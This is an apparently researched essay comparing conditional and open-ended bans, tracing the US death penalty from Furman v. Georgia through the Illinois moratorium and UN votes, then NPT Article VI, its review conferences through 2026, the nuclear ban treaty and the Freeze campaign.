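The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) by five votes to four. William Furman had broken into a house at night and shot the owner through a closed door. The Court heard his case with those of two men sentenced to death for rape. No state had executed anyone since 1967, partly because civil rights lawyers were challenging death sentences wherever they could.

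The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In a short unsigned ruling, the majority held that executing the three men would violate it, but gave no reason. Each of the five then wrote a separate opinion:

- **William Brennan** concluded that the penalty was degrading, probably arbitrary, rejected by society and no more useful than prison. States "may no longer inflict it", he wrote.
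- **Thurgood Marshall** thought it excessive because life imprisonment would serve as well. He also thought that Americans would find it immoral if they knew the facts about it.
- **William Douglas** objected that judges and juries could choose death for the poor, the unpopular and black defendants while sparing the rich.
- **Potter Stewart** compared the sentences to being struck by lightning, because so few of the people convicted of similar crimes received them.
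- **Byron White** thought that states imposed the penalty too rarely for it to deter anyone.

Brennan and Marshall would have ruled out the death penalty for every crime. Stewart and White expressly left open whether it could ever be allowed, and Douglas did not decide whether a state could make death the automatic sentence for a crime.

The three also disagreed about what was wrong. Douglas thought the system was biased, whereas Stewart put racial discrimination aside as unproved and objected to the randomness. White objected to how rarely the penalty was used, so in principle a state could answer him by executing more people, which Brennan and Marshall would have opposed. Chief Justice Warren Burger made a similar point in his dissent, writing that on this approach the existing system had "yielded more mercy than the Eighth Amendment can stand".

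Cass Sunstein's judges, who reach incompletely theorised agreements, at least share a narrow explanation for their verdict. These five shared only the verdict.

Marshall fits the "never" position imperfectly. He wanted a permanent rule, but his case depended on evidence about deterrence and a prediction about public opinion, so new facts could in theory have undermined it.

Burger noted that there was "no majority of the Court on the ultimate issue" and told legislators how they might keep the death penalty. They could give juries standards to follow or define capital crimes more narrowly. They could also make death sentences mandatory, though he would have preferred total abolition if mandatory sentences were the only safe choice.

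According to a footnote in Douglas's opinion, Congressman Emanuel Celler had introduced separate bills, one to abolish executions and the other to suspend them while Congress considered whether the penalty was cruel or discriminatory. Neither bill became law, but a member who supported only one approach could have voted for that bill alone.

### How the states answered

Some observers expected *Furman* to end capital punishment in the United States, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Gregg v. Georgia*. Instead, Congress and at least 35 states passed new death penalty laws within four years. The justices reviewed Georgia's in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976). It worked like this:

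1. At the first stage of a trial, the jury decides only whether the defendant is guilty.
2. At a second hearing, it considers evidence for and against a death sentence.
3. It may choose death only if it finds beyond reasonable doubt at least one of ten listed aggravating circumstances, such as killing for money.
4. Georgia's supreme court automatically reviews each death sentence and compares it with the sentences in similar cases.

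Troy Gregg killed and robbed two men who had given him a lift. The jury sentenced him to death for both the murders and the robberies, but Georgia's supreme court threw out the death sentences for robbery, partly because juries had rarely imposed them for that crime. The US Supreme Court upheld the remaining death sentences by seven votes to two on 2 July 1976. Stewart and White voted with the majority, and Brennan and Marshall dissented.

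Other legislators had tried to prevent arbitrary sentencing by taking away the jury's choice. North Carolina, Louisiana and Oklahoma made the death penalty mandatory for all first-degree murders, as *Capital Punishment Cases 1976* explains. The Court struck down such laws by five votes to four on the same day it upheld Georgia's. The table shows how the justices voted.

| Justice | Old laws, 1972 | Georgia's new law, 1976 | Mandatory death sentences, 1976 |
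|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan, Marshall | Against | Against | Against |
| Stewart | Against | For | Against |
| White | Against | For | For |
| Douglas | Against | Retired | Retired |
| John Paul Stevens, who replaced Douglas | Not yet on the Court | For | Against |
| Lewis Powell | For | For | Against |
| Burger, Harry Blackmun, William Rehnquist | For | For | For |

The "never" justices kept some influence after Stewart and White accepted Georgia's law, because Stewart, Powell and Stevens still needed their two votes to strike down mandatory death sentences.

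#### Public opinion and new evidence

The new laws also weakened Brennan and Marshall's claims about the public. In 1972 Brennan had called society's rejection of the penalty "virtually total". Four years later Stewart, Powell and Stevens cited the 35 states as evidence that people still accepted the death penalty. By passing the same statutes, legislators had both answered the procedural objections and supplied evidence of public support.

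In *Gregg v. Georgia*, Marshall admitted that the new laws had a "significant bearing" on whether Americans found the death penalty morally acceptable. But his test had been what well-informed people would think. He cited a study, conducted after those laws passed, which found that Americans knew little about the death penalty and that informed people would hold significantly different opinions. He added that a popular punishment could still be excessive.

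Marshall then had to answer new research by the economist Isaac Ehrlich, who had tentatively estimated that each execution between 1933 and 1967 might have prevented eight murders. Marshall replied that the evidence for deterrence disappeared if the five most recent years were left out. His reply was good, but a justice who thought that execution violated human dignity even when it deterred murder would not have needed to dispute the estimate.

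#### Safeguards on paper

Stewart, Powell and Stevens concluded that Georgia's procedures "on their face" satisfied the concerns the Court had raised in Furman in 1972. The law was about three years old, so they could not know much about how juries would use it. Utah carried out the first execution under the new laws in January 1977, and American states have since executed more than 1,600 people.

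Better evidence about Georgia came in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). The legal scholar David Baldus and his colleagues had studied more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases and found that, after allowing for many other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for defendants charged with killing a white person as for those charged with killing a black person. The justices upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence 5–4 because the statistics did not prove that anyone had discriminated in his case. Douglas had died by then, but he probably would not have thought the ruling answered his objection.

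### The Bar Association's resolution of 1997

In February 1997 the American Bar Association, the country's largest organisation of lawyers, asked each jurisdiction with the death penalty to stop executions until it had adopted policies meant to ensure that courts handled capital cases "fairly and impartially, in accordance with due process", as quoted by PBS, and to minimise the risk of executing innocent people. The policies included providing competent defence lawyers, working to eliminate racial discrimination in sentencing, and not executing people with intellectual disabilities or people who were under 18 at the time of the crime.

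The American Bar Association (1997) added that, apart from its existing policies on those last two groups, it "takes no position on the death penalty". "Until" usually suggests that executions would be acceptable after the reforms, but this disclaimer weakens that suggestion by leaving the question open. The 2025 statement has no such disclaimer.

The report behind the resolution was more encouraging to "never" advocates. According to the Roanoke Times' *American Bar Association May Seek Execution Ban* (1997), two groups within the Association wanted a halt "unless and until greater fairness and due process prevail". They also wrote that efforts to build a fair system had failed, and a reader could easily conclude that the next effort would fail too.

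The Association's House of Delegates passed the resolution by 280 votes to 119. The Associated Press reported that the Association's president and the Clinton administration opposed it. Robert Gray, a lawyer from Virginia, argued that capital crime was reprehensible and that racial discrimination in executions was just as unacceptable. Someone who wants the state to execute murderers could still agree with him.

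Committed abolitionists welcomed the resolution too. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers praised the call in *Commending the ABA for its Call for an Immediate Moratorium* while "reiterating and reinforcing" its opposition to the death penalty. The Center for Genetics and Society later did much the same with the moratorium on heritable editing. Sojourners' *Arbitrary, Racist, and Unfair* (1997) described the vote as "exciting and hopeful news" for people working for abolition. The magazine summarised the demand as a halt "at least until" states could carry out the penalty fairly, wording that allows for a permanent halt.

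Other bar associations soon copied the idea. The Pennsylvania bar called for a moratorium in October 1997, and the Philadelphia Bar Association (1997) followed in November, when its board voted 18 to 10 in favor. Both calls used the word "until" to make the moratorium conditional.

The American Bar Association named no body that could declare its conditions met. It later published a guide, *Death Without Justice*, to help states review their own systems. Each state would judge its own progress, and an official who wanted to resume executions could call the local system fair. The conditions were specific enough for critics to check, though, and meeting one did not settle the others. The Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in 2002 and of those who committed their crimes as minors in 2005, but complaints about bad lawyers and racial bias remained.

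### From moratorium to abolition in Illinois

George Ryan, then a Republican legislator, voted to reinstate the death penalty in Illinois in 1977. By January 2000 he was governor. The state had executed 12 people under the new law, while 13 others had left death row because courts or prosecutors abandoned the cases against them. On 31 January he halted executions until he had "moral certainty" that no innocent person would be put to death.

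Ryan still described himself as a supporter of capital punishment. He appointed a commission of lawyers, judges and others to recommend reforms. In April 2002 its members made 85 proposals, including video recordings of police interrogations and a shorter list of crimes punishable by death. They agreed unanimously that no system could guarantee that courts would never again sentence an innocent person to death, and a narrow majority favoured abolition.

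This made Ryan's condition almost impossible to meet if he took it literally. By then he had also begun to doubt the death penalty more generally. In January 2003, days before leaving office, he pardoned four prisoners on death row and commuted the sentences of more than 160 others.

Legislators adopted some of the commission's reforms later that year. Prosecutors could still seek death sentences and juries still imposed them, but Ryan's Democratic successors, Rod Blagojevich and Pat Quinn, kept the moratorium. Quinn told voters in 2010 that he supported the death penalty for the worst crimes.

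In January 2011 the state House voted 60 to 54 for abolition, giving the bill exactly the 60 votes it needed. The Senate passed it 32 to 25. Quinn signed the bill in March, saying he had found no way to make the system free of mistakes, and commuted the last 15 death sentences.

### Why Georgia resumed executions and Illinois didn't

The pivotal justices had complained that juries were choosing without guidance, so Georgia's legislators could meet the Court's objections as soon as a statute listing aggravating circumstances took effect. Ryan, by contrast, had asked for near certainty about a result, which no statute can supply because witnesses can still lie and laboratories can still mix up samples.

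It also mattered who had to act before executions could resume. Georgia passed a new law, prosecutors used it, and Gregg's appeal forced the justices to decide whether it was constitutional. Nobody could force the governor of Illinois to decide whether that state's reforms were adequate. Ryan and his successors could keep blocking executions without having to prove that the reforms had failed.

The politics of *Furman* and the Illinois moratorium also differed. In *Furman*, judges had taken a decision away from elected legislators, many of whom wanted it back. By 1976 about two-thirds of Americans told Gallup they favoured the death penalty for murder. In Illinois, a Republican governor who had once voted for the death penalty suspended executions because of mistakes in his own state's courts. Supporters of capital punishment could share his worry about executing innocent people, and new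 exonerations during the moratorium sustained it.

Illinois might still have resumed executions if voters had elected a different governor, because a governor's moratorium lasts only if the next governor supports it, whatever conditions the first one announced. Parris Glendening, the Democratic governor of Maryland, halted executions in May 2002 while researchers finished a study of racial bias. They reported in January 2003 that prosecutors were more likely to seek death when the victim was white. Robert Ehrlich, a Republican, took office that month and ended the moratorium despite their finding. The state executed a man in 2004 and did not abolish the penalty until 2013.

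In 1965 Britain's Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder for a five-year trial period, and in 1969 it made abolition permanent, as Burger mentioned in a footnote to *Furman*. The sunset clause would have brought hanging back automatically unless Parliament acted, so the default favoured supporters of the penalty. Abolitionists won because they had a parliamentary majority when the trial was coming to an end.

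### The UN resolutions that name abolition as the aim

Since 2007 the UN General Assembly has voted every two years on a worldwide moratorium, according to *Vote for a universal moratorium* by ECPM, a French group that campaigns against the death penalty. The resolutions ask governments to stop executions "with a view to abolishing the death penalty", whereas the American Bar Association left the final outcome open.

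In the latest vote, on 13 November 2026, 133 countries voted in favour, 33 voted against and 16 abstained. The United States, China, India, Iran and Japan were among the opponents, according to Business Standard's *India votes against UNGA resolution seeking moratorium on death penalty* (2026). That report describes it as a General Assembly vote, but The Tribune's *"Travesty to term" capital punishment "state-inflicted death"* places it in the Third Committee, where all members vote on human rights texts before the full Assembly does.

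| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Committee, November 2007 | 99 | 52 | 33 |
| General Assembly, December 2007 | 104 | 54 | 29 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 130 | 32 | 22 |
| Third Committee, November 2026 | 133 | 33 | 16 |

In the committee, the resolution gained 34 supporters and lost 19 opponents in 19 years, even though its drafters never hid their aim of abolition. A campaign can sometimes grow, then, without leaving its final goal open. But the resolution is not binding, and many of the governments that support it had already abolished the penalty or stopped using it, so they gave up little by voting for it. The growing majority may be more a result of abolition than a cause of it.

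As a concession to governments that keep the death penalty, the 2026 text also reaffirms that every country may choose its own legal penalties in accordance with international law. But it asks countries that have abolished the death penalty not to bring it back, and it makes no exception for better courts or new evidence on deterrence. A government that wants to repair its courts and then resume executions has little reason to vote for it, but could accept the American Bar Association's resolution.

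India's representative argued that there was "no international consensus against capital punishment". Many of the countries with the most executions appear to share that view. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reports that Amnesty International recorded at least 2,707 executions in 17 countries in 2025, up 78% from the year before and the most since 1981. Iran carried out at least 2,159 of them. The total excludes the thousands of executions Amnesty believes China carries out in secret. By the end of that year 113 countries had abolished the death penalty, so executions can rise even as fewer countries carry them out.

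### Does reform entrench the penalty?

Abolitionists have long disagreed about whether to help make the death penalty fairer, much as campaigners against slavery and animal use have argued over reform. Carol and Jordan Steiker, legal scholars who had both clerked for Marshall, discussed the problem in a 2002 article, *Should Abolitionists Support Legislative "Reform" of the Death Penalty?* They worried that reforms could entrench the penalty by making it look more legitimate while changing little about who was executed.

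Their earlier article, *Sober Second Thoughts* (1995), had described how this might happen. After *Gregg*, the Supreme Court developed a large and complicated body of law on death sentences. Its complexity suggested strict control, but the Steikers thought the rules demanded rather little. A juror might find it easier to vote for death if she believed several courts would correct any mistake, and the public might assume that anyone finally executed must have deserved it.

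Other abolitionists defended arguments about fairness. Austin Sarat, a political scientist, welcomed the American Bar Association's resolution as part of a "new abolitionism". Its supporters could attack how courts reached death sentences without having to persuade people that a murderer didn't deserve to die. This approach won allies like Ryan, who might never have accepted a moral argument.

Abolitionists also have a humanitarian reason to support reform. An abolitionist who opposes providing better lawyers on the grounds that they would delay abolition by a decade is asking a prisoner who needs a competent lawyer this year to go without one.

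Georgia best illustrates the Steikers' worry. Legislators answered the procedural objections, and the Court's approval gave the new laws a constitutional endorsement that the old ones had lost. Even so, *Furman* spared more than 600 people then on death row, so it should not be counted as a defeat for abolitionists. Brennan and Marshall could not have spared them with only two votes. If they had refused to join the other three justices, those three would have been in a minority, and states could still have passed new laws.

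Illinois is harder to reconcile with a simple theory of entrenchment. The state enacted reforms in 2003 but abolished the penalty in 2011, partly because its governors kept the moratorium while the reforms took effect. If Blagojevich had declared the new safeguards sufficient and allowed executions to resume, the same reforms might have protected the penalty for much longer.

The Steikers later gave more weight to the opposite effect. In *Courting Death* (2016) they argued that the Court's rules had also made the penalty more fragile, by making capital cases slow and expensive and giving defence lawyers more ways to challenge them. National figures partly support both accounts. American courts imposed more than 300 death sentences in 1996 but a few dozen a year in the early 2020s. Falling murder rates and the spread of life sentences without parole also contributed to that decline. Yet states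 executed 47 people in 2025, the most since 2009, according to Ta Nea.

Long experience of trying to reform the death penalty can also turn "not yet" supporters into "never" ones. In 1972, Blackmun wrote that he abhorred the penalty and would vote against it as a legislator, but he thought the Constitution allowed it. He voted to uphold Georgia's new law in 1976. In 1994, after nearly two decades of reviewing death sentences, he concluded that no set of rules could make the system both consistent and fair to each defendant, and announced that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". Brennan had retired in 1990 and Marshall in 1991, so neither could vote with him.

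## Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Opponents of nuclear weapons have disagreed among themselves in much the same way as death penalty abolitionists. Some welcome agreements that limit the weapons, while others fear that limits help governments keep them. Since 1968 both groups have appealed to Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which governments promise to negotiate on disarmament without setting a deadline for finishing.

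The treaty divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to let international inspectors check their nuclear materials. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and the promise in Article VI. The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

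### What the article requires

Under Article VI of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" and "nuclear disarmament". The parties must also negotiate a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which would cover conventional weapons too.

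The phrase "at an early date" is vague, and it applies only to the arms race. The parties also agree to negotiate on nuclear disarmament, but the article doesn't say when disarmament will happen, or that it will happen at all. "Nuclear disarmament" can mean either having no nuclear weapons or the process of getting rid of them. The word "complete" appears only in the phrase about general disarmament. The preamble mentions "the liquidation of all their existing stockpiles", but as something governments hope to make easier, and as part of that same general disarmament treaty.

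The drafters set exact deadlines elsewhere in the treaty. Article III gives non-nuclear states 180 days to begin negotiating inspection agreements, which must take effect within 18 months of the start of the talks.

### How the drafters arrived at the wording

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The drafts contained nothing like Article VI. According to American documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, the other countries had a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status", and American negotiators came to want a more balanced treaty.

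India and Sweden wanted non-nuclear states to give up the bomb in exchange for specific measures, such as a ban on nuclear tests, an end to the production of material for warheads, and arms cuts by the superpowers (Harries, 2015, *Disarmament as Politics*). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union answered that insisting on these measures would make a treaty impossible. Jorge Castañeda, Mexico's ambassador, reluctantly agreed, saying that anyone who demanded immediate, specific steps from the nuclear powers was in effect opposed to any treaty.

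Castañeda proposed a duty to negotiate instead, and called it an "imperfect obligation". His draft still listed subjects for the talks, including a test ban and the liquidation of stockpiles, but in the final treaty these appear only in the preamble. Sweden gave up its package deal and tightened the new article with amendments that added "at an early date" and put the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". India kept insisting on the package, refused to sign, and exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

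Article VI was a fairly open case of constructive ambiguity. The non-nuclear states knew its promise was weak, and accepted it because most of them feared a neighbour getting the bomb more than they resented the superpowers' weapons.

Non-nuclear states also won two ways to press the nuclear states later. West Germany and Italy objected to a permanent treaty, which the Italian ambassador called an "iron corset". The drafters limited the treaty to 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it. The parties could also hold a conference every five years to review how governments were carrying out the treaty. British officials planned to tell the West Germans that these reviews would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear" states.

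### Limits or elimination

Supporters of the arms-control and abolition readings of Article VI disagree about almost every phrase. The nuclear-weapon states and many of their allies lean towards the arms-control reading, in which the article supports agreements that cap arsenals, make war less likely and gradually reduce the number of warheads. Most non-aligned governments and disarmament campaigners lean towards the abolition reading, in which it is a promise to eliminate nuclear weapons.

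| Words in Article VI | Arms-control reading | Abolition reading |
|---|---|---|
| "pursue negotiations in good faith" | Serious talks are enough, even if they fail | The talks must end in disarmament |
| "effective measures" | Caps, inspections and partial cuts all count | Measures count only if they lead to elimination |
| "at an early date" | Applies to the arms race, not to disarmament | After half a century, the delay is itself a sign of bad faith |
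| "general and complete disarmament" | Nuclear weapons can go only as the world disarms more widely | A separate goal, which can't be used to delay nuclear disarmament |

The two readings differ less in public statements than in practice, because governments that favour arms control rarely reject abolition outright. Britain, for example, has called nuclear disarmament its "ultimate goal" in a statement reported by the Acronym Institute. A government can say this sincerely and still have no plans to disarm this century.

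In *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty*, the international lawyer Marco Roscini (2015) takes a position between the camps. He argues that arms control is compatible with the article if it is the first step in a genuine effort to disarm, but not if governments use it to put off disarmament indefinitely. This seems right as law but is hard to apply, because a treaty that cuts each side to 1,500 warheads looks the same whether its signatories intend to go on to zero or stop there.

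Article VI is an inexact parallel to a conditional ban on superintelligence. The 2025 statement leaves open whether a prohibition should ever end, whereas Article VI leaves open when governments must reach a goal. If nobody acts, a ban with no end date stays in force, which suits "never" advocates. Inaction on a disarmament promise with no deadline instead suits the governments that have nuclear weapons, because they can keep them. The British AI bill's duty to seek a worldwide ban is closer to Article VI, since it also requires only an effort.

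### The extension of 1995

When the treaty's first 25 years ended in 1995, the parties could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries wanted renewable 25-year terms, so that the nuclear states would have to account for themselves at the end of each. But Canada had gathered more than 100 sponsors for indefinite extension, clearly a majority, and the conference adopted it without a vote on 11 May.

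In return, the conference gave non-nuclear states stronger reviews and a set of principles that called for a test-ban treaty by 1996 and named the elimination of nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. Governments finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

Harries compares the original 25-year term to a pressure valve, because it made the non-nuclear states' sacrifice look at least partly conditional. The treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 turned "an uneasy political compromise into the foundation of a permanent regime". After that, a dissatisfied country no longer had a date on which it could bargain over renewal. It could still complain at a review conference or leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice and a claim that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

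This leverage was probably weaker than it looked. If non-nuclear states had let the treaty expire to punish the United States and Russia, they would also have released their own neighbours from the promise not to build bombs. That risk to themselves helps explain why so many of them gave up the threat. Still, governments can take a threat seriously even when it isn't very credible, and the nuclear states might not have made the concessions in the 1995 principles without a deadline.

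### The court's opinion of 1996

In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave advocates of nuclear abolition their best legal argument. The UN General Assembly had asked the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split on part of that question but agreed unanimously that governments must both pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. In their reasoning they described Article VI as "an obligation to achieve a precise result – nuclear disarmament in all its aspects".

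Roscini thinks the judges misread Article VI. He argues that the ordinary meaning of "pursue negotiations" does not include finishing them, and that no country can guarantee an agreement that depends on others. He notes that Article III, in contrast, does oblige countries to conclude agreements. He also points out that the drafters could agree on Article VI because it didn't commit anyone to a disarmament treaty.

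Roscini's narrower reading still imposes duties on the nuclear states. In other disputes, international judges and arbitrators have held that a duty to negotiate rules out unjustified walkouts, abnormal delays and systematic refusals to consider the other side's proposals. A government that refused every invitation to disarmament talks for decades could therefore breach the article even on this reading. But good faith is presumed until bad faith is proven, and the absence of a treaty alone does not prove bad faith.

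The 1996 opinion was advisory, and it set no deadline. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to get a binding ruling by suing all nine nuclear-armed countries. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, since the other six had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In October 2016 the court dismissed all three, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. So no court has yet ruled on whether a nuclear state has broken Article VI.

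### The thirteen steps, and what became of them

The parties argued about the article at review conferences from early on. According to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, most participants at one early conference thought the nuclear states had not done enough to meet their obligations. In 2000 the parties agreed on what the missing "effective measures" were. Their thirteen practical steps included bringing the test-ban treaty into force, negotiating an end to the production of warhead material, and an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear states to totally eliminate their arsenals.

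IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* counts the 2000 conference among the most successful, especially given that India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons two years earlier and the US Senate had just rejected the test ban treaty. But the conference's text also accommodated the arms-control camp by calling on governments to disarm in a way that promoted "international stability" and left everyone's security undiminished. Any nuclear state could argue that a particular cut would fail that test, and even the unequivocal undertaking to disarm had no deadline.

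Some lawyers argue that the thirteen steps are an agreed interpretation of Article VI, which would make them a checklist for judging compliance. The nuclear states would do badly on it. One step called for preserving the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left in 2002. The following year an American diplomat told other parties that his government no longer supported all thirteen steps. Because the conferences work by consensus, governments that had won a promise at one could not make the others repeat it at the next. The 2005 conference ended without a substantive agreement.

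In 2010 the parties adopted a 64-point action plan. They have not agreed on a final document since, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The conferences of 2015 and 2022 both failed, but not directly over Article VI. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. These failures are poor evidence that vague disarmament language splits a coalition, because one government can block a consensus for reasons of its own.

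### The 2026 review conference

The most recent conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026 and ended on 22 May without agreement. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, did not put his final draft forward for adoption because he could see there was no consensus. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept this, and complained that the draft no longer included a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

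Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock, as one did in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that the conferences shouldn't focus on such issues. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, note how quickly people blamed the failure on one paragraph.

Flatoff and Kimball report that during the earlier bargaining over disarmament, the five nuclear states "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the text, even as they accused each other of arms build-ups and secret tests. The text shrank from 13 pages in the first draft to eight in the last. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened, including criticism of countries that were modernising and expanding their arsenals, and a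 call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. The drafters also removed the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty "does not imply indefinite possession" of the weapons. Supporters of abolition had used that principle to answer anyone who took the 1995 extension as permission to keep them.

Non-nuclear states did win one dispute. The United States tried to delete support for the test-ban treaty, but the large majority that favours the treaty kept the language in. But on negotiations, the final draft called only for "constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

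The two camps also disagreed over whether disarmament should wait for a safer world. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many non-nuclear states asked for commitments with dates, while some nuclear states wanted the text to acknowledge geopolitical tensions. According to a United Nations summary record, one delegation at an earlier preparatory meeting insisted that disarmament "must not be conditional on the geopolitical security environment". Article VI contains no such condition. A nuclear state that adds one can delay disarmament as long as it has dangerous rivals, and its own weapons help make those rivals dangerous.

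An InDepthNews opinion article quotes the American delegation as saying, more bluntly, that this was "not the nuclear disarmament treaty". The UN's account of the American closing speech doesn't include the remark, but it does record that the United States had been ready to accept the final draft. By then the disarmament section was apparently weak enough for at least one nuclear state to accept, and several non-nuclear governments were unhappy with it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded the parties afterwards that their legal obligations remained in force, and that nuclear states were wrong to expect others to keep their promises if they didn't keep their own. The next review conference is in 2031.

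### A separate treaty for abolitionists

By the 2010s many non-nuclear governments had lost patience with the NPT reviews. Egeland (2017), in *The Road to Prohibition*, writes that the endless meetings on nuclear disarmament "seldom produce materially significant agreements". *Disarmament Diplomacy and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* traces how a movement focused on the human consequences of nuclear war grew out of those reviews, moved to a UN working group in 2016, and then won a General Assembly mandate to negotiate a ban.

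On 7 July 2017 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, a NATO member, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies did not take part. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's, as the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* explains. The treaty has been in force since January 2021.

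Unlike Article VI, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons specifies an end state and has a deadline. In 2022 its members decided that a nuclear-armed country that joined would have ten years to destroy its weapons. The ten years begin only when such a country joins, and none has joined.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference ended in December 2026, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, though 46 other countries sent observers.

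The United States, Britain and France explained their opposition on the day of the vote in 2017, and said that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They argued that:

- the ban ignored the security problems that make countries rely on nuclear weapons, such as North Korea's programme
- it was incompatible with deterrence, which they credited with more than 70 years of peace in Europe and North Asia
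- it would deepen divisions and undermine the existing non-proliferation system.

Supporters reply that deterrence has to work every time, and that several false alarms during the Cold War came close to causing a nuclear war. They also say that the new treaty complements the NPT. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that participants repeated this view at the 2026 conference. They have a good case on this point, because members of the new treaty have stayed in the NPT, and a negotiated ban is a natural example of the "effective measures" that Article VI asks for. The security objection is harder to answer, because a country that disarmed while its rivals did not might well be less safe, and the ban has no mechanism for making rivals disarm together.

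Harries had warned in 2015 against both complacency and a separate treaty. He thought disarmament talks belonged within the NPT, but also that nuclear states were unwise to dismiss the humanitarian conferences, because this helped hard-liners argue that those states weren't serious. Later events seem to have proved him right about the conferences.

Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, claimed in 2026 that the new treaty was influencing nuclear powers anyway. She pointed to a British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law expanding compensation for victims of French tests, both within days of the conference. The timing is suggestive, but both measures address past tests, and neither commits a government to giving up its weapons.

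The abolitionists therefore wrote their own treaty but remained in the NPT. Decades of waiting for a promise without a date seem to have strained the coalition. It had not lost a common opponent, and no new law had forced its camps to define their terms. This risk comes more from vague deadlines than from vague exit conditions, since "never" advocates lose nothing while a ban remains in place.

### What the number of warheads shows

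The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Russia and the United States held about 90% of them.

Arms-control advocates can fairly point out that the nuclear stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths from its peak. That is a great deal of progress, if Article VI requires progress and not a particular end state. But the stockpile nearly doubled in the first 16 years under the same article, so the article's wording can't explain both the rise and the fall. The steepest cuts came with the end of the Cold War, through American–Soviet treaties and voluntary reductions by each side. Nobody can know whether diplomats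 would have achieved less without Article VI.

The totals also include thousands of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, so they understate the change when governments retire weapons and overstate it when governments dismantle them. A smaller arsenal of accurate missiles can be more threatening than a larger one of old bombs. Abolitionists can reply that the remaining 12,000 warheads are still enough to destroy most large cities, which falls far short of disarmament.

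The trend since the Cold War supports the arms-control camp less than the total does. New START expired in February 2026, leaving American and Russian strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The president of the General Assembly said at that conference that he expected the global arsenal to grow. The Foreign Ministry of Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, proposed telling the 2026 conference that progress had "stalled" and that a new arms race was under way. If stockpiles rise while no negotiations are taking place, the nuclear states will struggle to satisfy even Roscini's modest reading of Article VI.

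### The Freeze campaign

In 1980, while nuclear stockpiles were still growing, the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Arms controllers liked the freeze because it would stop new, accurate missiles that might tempt one side to strike first. Abolitionists could treat it as the first step towards eliminating nuclear weapons, as Forsberg did.

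The Freeze left the final goal open, much as Article VI does, but it was far more specific about the present. Inspectors with access could tell whether a country was still building missiles. The Freeze also applied equally to both superpowers, which made it easier to defend against the charge of weakness.

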